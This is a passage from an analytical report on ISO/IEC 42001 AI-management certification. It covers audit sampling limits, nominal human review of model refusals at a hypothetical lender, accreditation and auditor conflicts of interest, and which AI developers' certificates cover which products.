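|---|---|---|
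| 25 | 72% | 22% |
| 60 | 95% | 45% |
| 300 | Over 99% | 95% |

An auditor who finds no skipped reviews in a sample of 25 can therefore be fairly confident that the lender isn't skipping much more than a tenth of its reviews, but not that it is skipping fewer than a tenth. If officers had skipped 11% of reviews, a sample of 25 would still come out clean about one time in twenty.

At five minutes per record, checking 25 records would take about two hours and checking 300 would take 25 hours, nearly all of the lender's 3.5-day audit. Because this control is one of dozens, the auditor is much more likely to check 25.

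The certification rules require auditors to tell the client at the closing meeting that sampling introduces uncertainty, and to include a disclaimer in the written report. LRQA also warns its clients that an area may have problems even if the audit found none. The client, which already knows how it handles refusals, receives these warnings, but an applicant who sees the certificate on the client's website does not.

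The calculation also assumes that the auditor chooses files at random from the whole year. If a manager chooses the 25 files, or they all come from one quiet week, the percentages above don't apply. Sampling is also the wrong method for finding some failures. When a team leader confirms three hundred refusals in one click, each refusal gets its own log entry. An auditor who looks at 25 scattered entries may notice nothing, but sorting the whole log by time would show three hundred confirmations in the same second.

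### When the record looks right

Now suppose the officers log a review of all 10,000 refusals but sign 500 of them without opening the file. The log entries for those 500 have a name, a date and the word "confirmed", exactly like the other 9,500. An auditor will find only conforming records, whether they sample 25 entries or check all 10,000.

The general formula shows why. The chance of finding at least one failure is

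1 − (1 − *f* × *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>

where *f* is the share of reviews that failed, *d* is the chance that the record of a failed review looks different from a good one, and *n* is the size of the sample. For skipped reviews *d* is 1, because the entry is missing. For reviews that an officer signed without reading *d* is 0, and the whole expression is then 0 whatever the size of the sample. It would still be 0 if the officers had read none of the files.

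A better log would help where a larger sample does not. If the system recorded how long each officer had the file open, a two-second review would stand out and *d* would rise. Only the lender with strong review logs this time, so an auditor could find unread files much more easily at the lender that is less likely to have them. Even a detailed log can't establish that an officer read a file, since the officer could leave it open while doing something else.

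### What interviews and observation add

Auditors can draw on more than records. According to Schellman, its auditors typically interview staff in stage 2 and observe the processes of the management system. This addresses part of the problem. An auditor could ask a credit officer to open last Tuesday's files and explain why the refusals were right, what a score of 62 means, and when the officer last reversed a refusal. An officer who had been signing files without reading them would struggle to answer. An auditor might also learn that nobody has explained the model's weakness with self-employed applicants, or that officers think reversals count against them.

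It depends, though, on whether the auditor talks to the officers. Tamura describes stage 2 as document review and meetings with the owners of the management system, the owners of controls, and other relevant staff. The owner of the review control may be the head of lending, who has never reviewed a refusal. For clients with several certificates, Manimbo and Sigman recommend covering privacy, security and AI in a single meeting with each person, which saves the client time but may leave less time to discuss AI. ISO/IEC 42006 permits combined audits as long as their quality doesn't suffer.

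The officers also know that the auditor is coming, because the certification body agrees the dates with the client in advance. A guide from the client normally accompanies each auditor. The guide must not influence the audit, but the guide's duties can include witnessing it on the client's behalf. An officer may be less willing to say in front of a colleague that managers discourage reversals.

An auditor who watches an officer work can see that the officer reads the files, at least when someone is watching, but learns little about how many mistakes the officer catches. If each file takes ten minutes, the auditor sees twelve reviews in two hours. If the model is wrong in one proposed refusal in ten, there is a 28% chance that none of the twelve contains a mistake. When one does, the auditor has to recognise the mistake to know whether the officer missed it.

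ISO/IEC 17021-1 would allow a better test, because its list of methods is open-ended. An auditor could ask for the results of any exercise in which the lender planted mistaken refusals in the queue. Only the lender with strong review could produce them.

Practising auditors have published little about what they find when they examine human review. The three Schellman articles explain how to prepare and what to expect, but give no count of nonconformities and no example of a reviewer who approved outputs without reading them. Confidentiality may be the reason, and articles meant to attract clients are unlikely to include such cases anyway. The Canadian report includes more about difficulties, but it covers only one company and a draft. There is therefore little basis for saying how often interviews in ISO/IEC 42001 audits reveal that oversight is only nominal.

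### Grading a failure

When auditors find that the client has not met a requirement, they record a nonconformity and grade it. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Major nonconformity* reproduces the definition from ISO/IEC 17021-1, under which a nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's capability to achieve its intended results. For example, there may be significant doubt that effective process control is in place, or several minor failures on the same requirement may together point to a systemic failure. LRQA treats a nonconformity as minor if it is a weakness that has not significantly affected what the management system can do.

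*Major vs. minor nonconformities in the certification audit*, by the consultancy Advisera, gives an example from information security in which a company has a major nonconformity because its procedure requires daily backups but it makes them only a couple of times a month. By analogy, one missing review in a sample of 25 would probably be a minor nonconformity if the lender could explain it, while ten would probably be a major one.

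A finding's grade depends on the intended results, which the lender partly chooses. Suppose an auditor sees officers at both lenders confirm ten refusals in five minutes. At the lender with strong review, this casts doubt on whether officers can reverse 80% of mistaken refusals, and the finding could well be major. At the other lender, the same speed helps meet the objective of finishing 99% of reviews within two days.

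Auditors must also record each nonconformity against a specific requirement. If the auditor at the second lender can't connect the rushed reviews to a clause of the standard or one of the lender's own rules, the auditor can at most note an "opportunity for improvement", and may not recommend a specific solution.

### The certification decision

People who did not take part in the audit decide whether to grant the certificate. They work from the audit report, the client's response to any nonconformities and the auditors' recommendation. They can notice when the evidence doesn't support a conclusion, but they will rarely find something the auditors missed on site.

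The client must correct any major nonconformity before it gets a certificate, and the certification body must verify the correction. If this takes more than six months from the end of stage 2, the auditors must repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, the certification body only has to accept the client's plan to correct it. The lender could receive its certificate while officers are still skipping some reviews, if it has a credible plan to stop this. LRQA normally checks on such plans at its next visit.

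The certificate doesn't show how the audit was carried out or what it found. It has to identify the scope and the version of the statement of applicability, and state that it doesn't authorise product labelling. The audit report goes to the client, and the certification body generally can't disclose it without the client's consent. A lender with four minor findings about its review desk would therefore have a certificate that looks the same as that of a lender with none.

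### Surveillance and recertification

The certificate lasts three years. The certification body must carry out a surveillance audit at least once every calendar year, except in years when recertification is due, and the first must take place no more than twelve months after the certification decision. LRQA says it normally visits every six months. Each surveillance audit covers internal audits, earlier nonconformities, complaints, changes, continuing operational control and progress towards the client's objectives.

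Surveillance audits are short. Tamura puts them at a third of the initial audit time, which for the lender would be a little over one auditor day. Schellman says its auditors concentrate on clauses 8 to 10 and sample the Annex A controls. Clause 8 requires the lender to monitor whether its controls work, so a surveillance auditor has good reason to ask about the review of refusals every year, though little time to check the answer.

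The surveillance audit has an advantage over the first audit because the lender by then has a full year of records, most of them from months when nobody was preparing for a visit. An auditor could see whether officers reversed a smaller share of refusals after certification, or spent less time on each review as the queue grew.

AI systems can change a good deal between visits. The lender might replace its model two months after an audit, and officers who knew the old model's weaknesses wouldn't know the new one's. A certified client has to tell the certification body without delay about major changes to its management system and processes, but a new model that leaves the review procedure untouched might not count as a major change. In the Canadian trial, EY and the Standards Council of Canada also found it unclear how an auditor should judge overall conformity if a company managed older kinds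 of AI well and generative AI less well.

The certification body can also carry out audits at short notice or unannounced, to investigate complaints, respond to changes or follow up a suspension. Such a visit would avoid some of the problems with observation, because the officers would have no time to rehearse. But these audits need a trigger, such as a complaint, and applicants who were wrongly refused seldom know enough to make one.

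If the client persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or refuses the yearly audits, the certification body must suspend the certificate. Otherwise, a recertification audit follows in the third year, before the certificate expires. It covers the whole management system again and considers the earlier surveillance reports and the system's performance over the full cycle. At the lender's review desk, an auditor could therefore compare three years of reversals, complaints and staffing. If refusals had tripled over that period while the number of officers stayed the same, this audit would be the best chance to ask how the officers were still reading every file.

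## Who accredits and pays the auditors

The lender chooses and pays the certification body that audits it. If that body is too lenient with the credit officers, a refused applicant has no way to know. The main protection is accreditation, in which another organisation checks the certification body. But accreditation bodies also get part of their income from the certification bodies they check.

### The chain above the certificate

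Accreditation bodies are usually national. Britain has UKAS, the Netherlands has the Raad voor Accreditatie (RvA), the United States has the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), and Australia and New Zealand share JAS-ANZ. ISO/IEC 17011 is the international standard for accreditation bodies.

Under ANAB's *Management Systems Accreditation Manual* (2021), a certification body that wants accreditation must let ANAB assess its office and watch its auditors carry out both stages of a client's audit. A committee then decides whether to grant accreditation, which lasts up to five years. During that time, ANAB normally assesses the office once a year and watches at least one audit a year for each standard.

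At the certification body's office, ANAB checks whether the body follows the rules for certification work. At the witnessed audit, it judges whether the auditors are competent. ANAB does not repeat the audit. If an auditor picks 25 refusals from the lender's log, the ANAB assessor can't ask to see another, because the assessor is only an observer who "cannot actively pursue an assessment trail".

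ANAB probably won't attend the lender's audits. If a certification body carries out 400 ISO/IEC 42001 audits a year and ANAB picks one at random to observe, the lender has less than a 1% chance of seeing an ANAB assessor in three yearly audits.

Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated took over this system from the International Accreditation Forum and its counterpart for laboratories, ILAC. According to ENAC, Spain's accreditation body, 156 accreditation bodies joined it in 2025. Members that sign its mutual recognition arrangement accept each other's accreditations.

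| Who checks | Whom they check | What they examine | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification body | The lender | Whether its management system conforms and works, based on samples | Every year |
| ANAB | Certification body | Its procedures and records, and one audit team at work | Normally once a year for each |
| Other accreditation bodies | ANAB | Whether it accredits properly | Periodically |

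Mutual recognition spares companies from repeating an audit for each export market, but it also gives a certificate issued under a lax accreditation body the same formal standing as one issued under a strict body. The first auditor is the only party in this chain who might test whether the lender's officers catch mistakes.

### How to check a certificate

ANAB treats a certificate as accredited only if it carries ANAB's symbol. A certificate that covers several standards must show which ones the accreditation covers, because a firm accredited to certify quality management may not be accredited to certify AI management.

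The reader can then look up the certification body in the accreditation body's public directory to see whether its accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001. ANAB also publishes suspensions and withdrawals. The reader can also search for the certified company in CertSearch, a global database that IAF set up for validating accredited certificates. If the company isn't there, the certification body should be able to explain why.

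These checks show that the certificate is genuine and current, but not that the audit was thorough. They also don't help count unaccredited certificates. The first edition of ISO's yearly count to include ISO/IEC 42001, described in Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025*, covers only certificates from accredited bodies.

### Certificates came before accreditation

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 began before ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023. On 9 October 2023, SGS (2023), a large Swiss certification firm, announced that it had certified AI Clearing, which makes software for monitoring construction, against the final draft.

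ANAB opened its accreditation programme in January 2024. According to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001*, 15 certification bodies had applied before ANAB accredited any. Schellman was the first to be accredited and announced it on 24 September 2024, nearly a year after the SGS certificate (Schellman, 2024). BSI, the British standards firm, announced that December that RvA had accredited it (BSI, 2024). RvA also accredited DNV, whose first accredited certificate went to the IT company Cognizant.

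Other countries took longer. UKAS granted its first accreditation for the standard, also to BSI, in November 2025. TÜV Rheinland's Japanese company received Japan's first, which took effect on 14 January 2026 (TÜV Rheinland, 2026). *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that JAS-ANZ had accredited four certification bodies by September 2026.

Accreditation also meant less before ISO/IEC 42006 came out in July 2025, because accreditation bodies had to rely on the general rules for management systems and whatever they added themselves. Sartoretto reports that the Standards Council of Canada, for example, used a draft of ISO/IEC 42006 to accredit its first certification body, MHM Advisory. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* now lists the published version among its requirements.

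A company certified in September 2024 can hold the same certificate until September 2027. Some certificates still valid in December 2026 are therefore based on an initial audit that predates ISO/IEC 42006, although later surveillance audits should follow that standard.

### What an unaccredited certificate is worth

As the SGS example shows, a firm can issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without accreditation. Some of these certificates are hard to avoid because IAS, another accreditation body, accepts applications only from certification bodies that already have at least one certified customer in each area they apply for (IAS, 2023).

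The credibility of an unaccredited certificate depends on the reputation of the firm that issued it. A firm can audit carefully without accreditation, and Schellman's auditors were no less competent before it was accredited. But no accreditation body checks an unaccredited firm's work, so a careless firm could spend an afternoon reading the lender's procedures, interview none of the credit officers and still issue a certificate that looks much the same.

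Jose Costa of MHM Advisory, quoted by Sartoretto, warns about cheap offers of this kind. BSI (2025) mentions concern about a "wild west" of unchecked or unaccredited providers. Both firms sell accredited certification and gain if customers insist on it, but their argument is sound, because a reader who knows nothing else about the certification body cannot reliably estimate how often it passes companies that should fail.

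Early certificates did not automatically become accredited when the certification bodies that issued them gained accreditation. Under ANAB's manual, a newly accredited certification body may issue accredited certificates to clients whose audits ANAB watched and found satisfactory. Other existing clients must first pass a surveillance or recertification audit after the date of accreditation. The certification body can't backdate the new certificate.

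Announcements can blur the difference between a certificate and an accredited certificate. The American audit firm A-LIGN certified the AI video company Synthesia in September 2024 and announced its own accreditation on 23 October (A-LIGN, 2024). It added that Synthesia and other customers "will now have accredited ISO 42001 certification". Under the manual, that could have been true immediately for a client whose audit ANAB had watched, but other clients would normally have needed another audit first. SGS's *ISO/IEC 42001 Trustworthy Certification in the Age of AI* (2025) lists the company's first certificate and its first accredited certificate as separate achievements.

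### The company chooses and pays its auditor

Suppose two accredited certification bodies bid for the lender's business. One would compare how often each officer reverses refusals and ask for the results of any test with planted mistakes. The other would check 25 log entries and interview the head of lending. A lender whose review is only nominal has a strong incentive to choose the second.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 recognises that payment by the client is a potential threat to a certification body's impartiality. Certification bodies that ask awkward questions may lose clients to those that don't, even if both are honest.

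The same problem exists between certification bodies and the bodies that accredit them. Certification bodies pay ANAB's fees and have some choice of accreditation body. BSI, for example, holds accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001 from ANAB, UKAS and RvA (BSI, 2026). An accreditation body that became much stricter than the others could lose business to them.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how much this conflict matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on 473 of these factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half were randomly placed under different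 rules for 2009 and 2010.

| | Usual rules | Experimental rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The factory paid, on average about 24,000 rupees | A central fund paid a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Re-checks | Very little oversight | Independent engineers re-measured a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
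| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more |

To check how honest auditors were under the usual rules, the researchers also sent engineers to re-measure emissions at some of the factories that had chosen their own auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit for particulate matter, a common air pollutant, but the engineers found 59% above it. Auditors had also reported 73% of readings in a narrow band just under the limit, while the engineers found only 19% there.

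Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The usual fee was often less than the cost of taking the measurements, so Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors frequently did not take them all.

Under the experimental rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported higher pollution where the experimental rules applied, so better auditors joining the experiment don't fully explain the improvement. The factories also polluted less, especially those that had been the dirtiest.

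Duflo and colleagues count ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, among the markets where the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor. ISO/IEC 42001 works the same way. But they caution that their results may not apply to other sectors, and some differences between sectors are important.

Gujarat's factories faced closure if they didn't submit an audit, so many probably wanted the cheapest acceptable report. A company that voluntarily seeks ISO/IEC 42001 certification may want to learn from it. Certification bodies also face accreditation assessments, whereas Gujarat's auditors worked with very little oversight. Both differences suggest that outright fabrication should be rarer in ISO audits.

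However, human oversight is harder to re-check than pollution. An engineer can take a second sample from the same chimney and compare two numbers. A second auditor at the lender would have to plant mistaken refusals or reopen files and judge each one. A lenient audit of the review desk is therefore less likely to be discovered than a false pollution reading.

The experiment also can't show which change produced the results, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforce each other. If auditors had received higher pay without re-checks, for example, factories could still have paid them on the side for a good report. Paying ISO auditors from a central fund might therefore achieve little on its own.

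ISO auditors who depend on the audited firm for business probably also tend to see fewer problems, and the same auditors could probably do better under different incentives. The 29% figure, however, should not be applied to ISO audits.

### Who pays for supplier audits

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) is a larger study and covers audits that look more like ISO audits. It analyses nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. One of the world's largest supply-chain auditors carried out the audits to check whether factories met the labour standards in their customers' codes of conduct.

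Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when the team included someone who had audited the same supplier before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

Unlike in the Gujarat experiment, the researchers did not randomly assign who paid for the audits, so suppliers that pay for their own might have fewer violations to find. This makes the result weaker evidence that payment itself changes what auditors report, though it is consistent with the experiment and comes from many more countries.

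The findings on experience and repeat visits also matter for ISO/IEC 42001. Few auditors have worked with the standard for long, and a certification body may send the same person to the lender every year. That person will know the review desk well, but Short and colleagues argue that returning auditors tend to recheck the areas they highlighted before and to side with managers.

In 2012, a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met SA8000, a standard for working conditions that forbids such hazards. One disaster doesn't show how often auditors miss them, but a locked exit is much easier for an auditor to see than a credit officer's habit of signing files without reading them.

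### What restrains certification bodies

ISO certification bodies have several reasons not to be too lenient. They must follow rules on impartiality, and ISO/IEC 42006 includes clauses on this and on conflicts of interest (ISO/IEC, 2025). They may not sell management system consultancy, so the firm that audits the lender's review procedure can't also have written it.

Formal rules are not enough to ensure accurate audits. Auditors in Gujarat misreported more than a quarter of the readings, even though the state required them to renew their certification every two years, limited how many factories each team could audit, and did not let a firm audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports also risked losing their licence.

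ANAB can suspend or withdraw a certification body's accreditation. If ANAB finds a serious failure, the certification body normally has 30 days to submit a plan and 60 to show that it has fixed the problem. Otherwise it faces suspension, during which it can't issue new accredited certificates. ANAB starts to withdraw accreditation if it has reliable evidence of fraud. The certification body must then make every reasonable effort to withdraw its accredited certificates within 90 days, and ANAB publishes the body's name.

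Losing accreditation could ruin a certification business, so these penalties should deter fabrication. They are less likely to deter an auditor from accepting a weak explanation for why officers reversed only 4 of 10,000 refusals, because doing so may not break any specific rule.

Witnessed audits are also a weaker check than the ones in Gujarat, where engineers came unannounced after the auditor had left and measured everything again. A certification body sends ANAB the audit plan and team details beforehand, so it knows which audit ANAB will attend and can assign its best people to it. Clients can't easily refuse to be watched, though, because the certification body must then remove ANAB's symbol from the client's certificate or withdraw the certificate.

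Reputation may restrain larger certification bodies more than any rule, because one with thousands of clients has much more to lose from a scandal than from one unhappy client. But lenient audits are unlikely to be discovered while audit reports stay confidential. Duflo and colleagues point out that where clients choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency can be good for business. Certified companies' customers could counter this by insisting on strict certification bodies, if they could tell which ones were strict.

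Accreditation bodies could come closer to the Gujarat re-checks by sending their own auditors, unannounced, to a random sample of certified companies. At the lender, these auditors could reopen files or plant mistaken refusals and compare the results with the original audit report. This would cost more than watching one audit a year, and companies would have to agree to it as a condition of certification.

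### The allegations against Delve

In 2026 a dispute over Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, drew attention to another possible conflict of interest. Delve promised to use AI agents to get companies through compliance certification in days instead of weeks or months. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, one of its founders said in January 2026 that the company had more than 1,000 customers.

IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reported that an anonymous whistleblower had accused Delve of fabricating evidence for ISO/IEC 27001 certification and for SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm assesses a company's security controls. The whistleblower also alleged that Delve sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, denied the allegations and called them "falsified" and "AI-generated",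 according to Infinity Compliance, a compliance news site.

IANS treats the allegations as unproven, and they concern security certification rather than ISO/IEC 42001, so they are not evidence that AI certificates are unreliable. But the business model they describe creates a conflict of interest even if everyone is honest. If a software company prepares a client's evidence and recommends the auditor, an auditor that gets most of its work through such recommendations has a reason to please the software company as well as the client. ANAB can monitor a certification body more closely if the body's relationships create a real or perceived conflict of interest, or if its certification activity increases.

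## Which AI developers are certified and what their certificates cover

Even a strict auditor examines only what falls within the certificate's scope. A lender might leave out car loans, and an AI developer might leave out how it trains its models, how its own staff use them, or all its unreleased models. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM all advertise ISO/IEC 42001 certification, but they describe quite different scopes.

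### How many certificates there are

The ISO Survey 2025 has the best count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. It covers accredited certificates valid on 31 December 2025. Global ACI puts the total for all the standards in the survey at more than 3.28 million certificates. ISO 9001 has 1,611,729 of these, and the standards for environmental management (ISO 14001) and workplace safety (ISO 45001) together have 1.34 million. That leaves about 330,000 for the other standards in the survey, including ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001.

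The 2024 figures set a rough upper limit on the number of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates in 2025. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024*, a summary with no entry for ISO/IEC 42001, lists 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001 and about 271,000 for all the standards outside the three largest. If that group didn't shrink in 2025, ISO/IEC 42001 can't have had more than about 70,000 certificates, or 4% of the figure for ISO 9001. The true number is probably much lower, because the older standards are likely to have grown too. The place to check is the survey's own tables.

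Growth rates will also need careful interpretation. In GlobalSTD's summary, ISO/IEC 27001 certificates more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, and ISO 9001 certificates rose by 76%. More complete reporting may explain much of the jump, since neither standard is likely to have become that much more popular in a year. According to the consultancy Mesopartner, the survey's figures depend on which certification bodies take part, and some important ones in Japan, Britain and the United States were missing in 2019.

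Company announcements are a poor substitute for the survey. NovelVista, a training company, repeats an estimate from "industry compilations" that about 350 organisations had certificates by mid-2026. If those compilations rely on announcements, they leave out certified companies that never announced their certificates.

Many announcements also claim a first. AWS was the first major cloud provider to announce a certificate, IBM the first major developer of open-source models, and KPMG (2025) the first of the Big Four accounting firms' international entities. The power company Iberdrola España (2025) was the first multinational in Spain to certify a "global process". These claims can all be true, but they don't show how many certificates exist. A company can also have more than one certificate. KPMG mentions separate certifications for its member firms in Australia, Spain, India and the United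 States.

### What leading developers hold

AWS announced its certification in November 2024. The certificate covered four services, according to Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*: Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models; Q Business, an assistant for companies; Textract, which extracts text from documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. Schellman was the certification body, according to *AWS achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Artificial Intelligence Management System accredited certification*, HKU SPACE AI Hub's repost of the original announcement.

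Anthropic followed in January 2025, also with a certificate from Schellman (Anthropic, 2025). Microsoft describes its certified products in its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* and in an announcement about its Azure cloud business. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* gives neither a date nor a certification body.

| Developer | What the company describes as covered | Certification body | Documents it offers |
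|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe | Schellman | Certificate, for customers, through AWS Artifact |
| Anthropic | "Our AI management system"; a help article lists it for commercial products | Schellman | Certificate on its Trust Center; copies of compliance documents on request |
| Microsoft | 365 Copilot and 365 Copilot Chat | Not named in the overview | Certificate and audit report on its Service Trust Portal |
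| Microsoft | Azure AI Foundry Models, including OpenAI's models on Azure, and Security Copilot | Mastermind | Certificate and report on its Service Trust Portal |
| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models, as AI producer and provider | Not named on the security page | An "ISO SoA" (statement of applicability) on its trust portal, with no standard named in the title |

IBM, Salesforce and SAP also hold certificates. Schellman audited IBM for its Granite models, Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* names the company's AI Platform, Agentforce and Slack AI, and SAP's certificate is from MSECB. The table doesn't list Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer, but any of them may hold a certificate. Readers can search Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory* by company, certificate number or standard, but it covers only Schellman's clients. CertSearch draws on many certification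 bodies.

Schellman certified AWS, Anthropic and IBM, so their three certificates are not independent evidence that AI developers are well run. The strength of all three depends on how well Schellman's auditors spot oversight that exists only on paper. If the auditors tend to miss it, they would probably have missed it at all three companies.

The companies sometimes describe certification loosely. OpenAI lists its certificates under "Our accreditations", and Microsoft calls Mastermind "ISO-accredited", although the accreditation came from IAS and ISO doesn't accredit anyone. Microsoft makes a more important mistake in its Azure announcement, where it includes human oversight in the "broad range of requirements" that the standard addresses. Human oversight appears only in the standard's guidance, so Microsoft could have obtained the certificate without an auditor examining any human oversight.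 Anthropic's announcement mentions "established roles, responsibilities and oversight", where "oversight" could equally mean managers supervising a programme or people watching a model.

### Scopes that list products

AWS and Microsoft define their scopes by product, so customers can easily see which products are listed. AWS named Amazon Transcribe in its 2024 announcement, for example. Customers cannot rely on that announcement for services it does not list, but AWS may have added services since then and keeps a current list on its website.

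OpenAI's description is much broader, but harder to apply to a particular product. Its *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, lists eight business products, including ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding assistant Codex and the API platform through which developers use OpenAI's models. The table shows which products fall within the scope of SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and the privacy standard ISO/IEC 27701, but it has no column for ISO/IEC 42001.

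OpenAI presents the table as a record of security and privacy controls, and it may have gained the AI certificate after July, so the missing column doesn't mean that the certificate excludes these products. But coverage does differ between products. ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence, a platform for running customer-service agents, each lack one of the three ticks. A company that uses Presence to answer its customers can look up which security audits cover Presence, but for AI management it has only a general sentence about "consumer and business AI products and models". The scope printed on the certificate should be more precise.

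Anthropic's public pages are similarly unclear about whether its certificate covers consumer products. Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 42001 in a help article about commercial products such as Claude for Work and its API, and refers users of its consumer products to another article. That could mean that the certificate excludes consumer products, or only that business customers are the ones who ask about certificates. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives a date and a description of the standard but doesn't state the certificate's scope.

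Some certificates have a narrower scope than their headlines suggest. Iberdrola España's announcement is headed "on the cutting edge with certification for corporate use of generative AI", but the certificate covers GURIA, an assistant for its employees. Other scopes don't name any AI systems. Certiquality (2025), an Italian certification body, certified the accounting firm EY S.p.A. for a list of activities that begins with auditing accounts and giving financial and strategic advice. A client who reads this list can't tell which AI tools the auditor looked at.

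### Training, internal use and unreleased models

For the lender, human oversight means credit officers who catch wrongful refusals. A company that builds AI models also needs people who can notice a model behaving badly during training and halt the work, or stop an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks, often without anyone approving each step) from damaging the company's own computers. These people may not be involved with any product the company sells.

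Training is the most likely of these activities to be in scope. OpenAI's description includes "models" and its role as a producer, and it would be odd to certify a company for producing models but leave out how it makes them. The same reasoning applies to IBM's certification for Granite. Anthropic mentions policies to ensure that AI systems are "designed, developed, and deployed" responsibly. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the scope to include every significant process relevant to the AI system, and an auditor could reasonably insist that training is one.

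But none of these descriptions explicitly mentions training, though a scope could easily do so. DNV's *Almawave earns ISO/IEC 42001 certification* describes a scope that covers the "development, production and delivery" of an Italian company's AI platform. Even that wording doesn't show whether the auditor examined how staff monitor a training run or only how they approve the finished software.

Microsoft's certificate for Foundry Models covers OpenAI's models on Azure, but OpenAI trains those models. A lender that builds its scoring tool on one of them would need OpenAI's certificate for any assurance about training, Microsoft's for the service that runs the model, and its own for the officers who review refusals. Microsoft tells customers they can use its certification in their own compliance work but must engage an assessor for their own controls and processes.

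It is less clear whether the certificates cover developers' internal use of AI. ISO/IEC 42001 distinguishes the roles of developing, providing and using AI, and OpenAI's description names only the roles of producer and provider. OpenAI is also a user of AI when its engineers have agents write and test code. An auditor might count this as part of producing models, since the code may end up in the next model, but the published wording doesn't require that. The descriptions from AWS and Microsoft name services for customers, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't address internal use.

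Iberdrola España's certificate shows that a company can certify its internal use of AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that an organisation has to assess the risks of a certified system, so it must at least have recorded that the system takes actions. If a developer's certificate doesn't cover its internal agents, its management system might contain no such record.

Unreleased models are the hardest to classify as inside or outside a certificate's scope. Suppose a developer has agents built on a new model write code for its own engineers from April, and starts selling the model in June. If the scope lists products, the agents work outside it for two months. The developer could have nobody watching them during that time and still keep its certificate. An auditor could object if the internal use was also a test of the coming product, but a model that the developer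 never sells might never come into scope.

OpenAI's phrase "consumer and business AI products and models" could mean every model OpenAI has or only those it offers to customers. The public descriptions from AWS, Anthropic and Microsoft don't mention unreleased models either. The certificates and statements of applicability may be more specific, but readers can't tell from the announcements alone whether an auditor examined oversight of unreleased models.

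### What outsiders can read

The certificate gives the scope, the statement of applicability lists the controls, and the audit report contains the auditors' findings. An outsider would need all three documents to find out whether anyone oversees a developer's internal agents.

Certificates are the easiest documents to obtain. EY's Italian advisory company has put its certificate online in full. The certificate, issued by ACM CERT (2026), includes the company's address in Milan, the deadline for the first surveillance audit, the date of the statement of applicability and the number of the audit report, so a customer can identify exactly which documents to ask for. The on-site audit ended on Friday 17 April 2026, the report has the same date, and the certificate is dated the following Monday. That left the people who decide on certification little time to question the final report, though they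 may have seen parts of it earlier.

Statements of applicability are harder to find. SAP has a public page for its own. OpenAI lists an "ISO SoA" on its trust portal, but the title doesn't show which standard it is for, and OpenAI also holds ISO/IEC 27001 certification, which requires a statement of applicability too. AWS, Anthropic and Microsoft don't mention one in their announcements.

Microsoft does the most to share its audit reports, which normally go only to the client. It offers reports for 365 Copilot, Foundry Models and Security Copilot on its Service Trust Portal. Their usefulness depends on how much detail the auditors included. A report that describes a sample of decisions and what reviewers did with them would be evidence about oversight, but one that only lists clauses and marks each as conforming would add little to the certificate.

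AWS doesn't disclose its audit report, but according to Patil, it passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 "with no findings". This result is favorable, but it covers only what the auditors sampled on a visit that normally takes about a third as long as the first audit. It also depends on the objectives AWS set for itself, which Patil doesn't describe. The lender with nominal review, which finishes 99.5% of its reviews on time, could also pass with no findings.

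A customer who obtained every document might still not learn who oversees the AI. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications built on large language models and found that writers regularly call for human oversight without specifying who reviews the outputs, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule them. The developers' announcements also omit these details. A customer could ask which team can shut down an agent, what hours that team works, and when it last shut one down.

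### Why developers get certified

Companies are fairly open about wanting certificates to help them sell. The software company Airship (2026) advertises its certificate as a way to "streamline procurement" and protect its customers' brands. Ontra, which sells software to investment funds, says ISO/IEC 42001 fills a gap for firms that already check suppliers for SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001. Thunai, a small AI company, calls the standard "voluntary but mandatory" because large customers want detailed documents on AI governance before they sign. These marketing texts give no figures on how often customers insist on a certificate, but the companies have little reason to invent a commercial motive.

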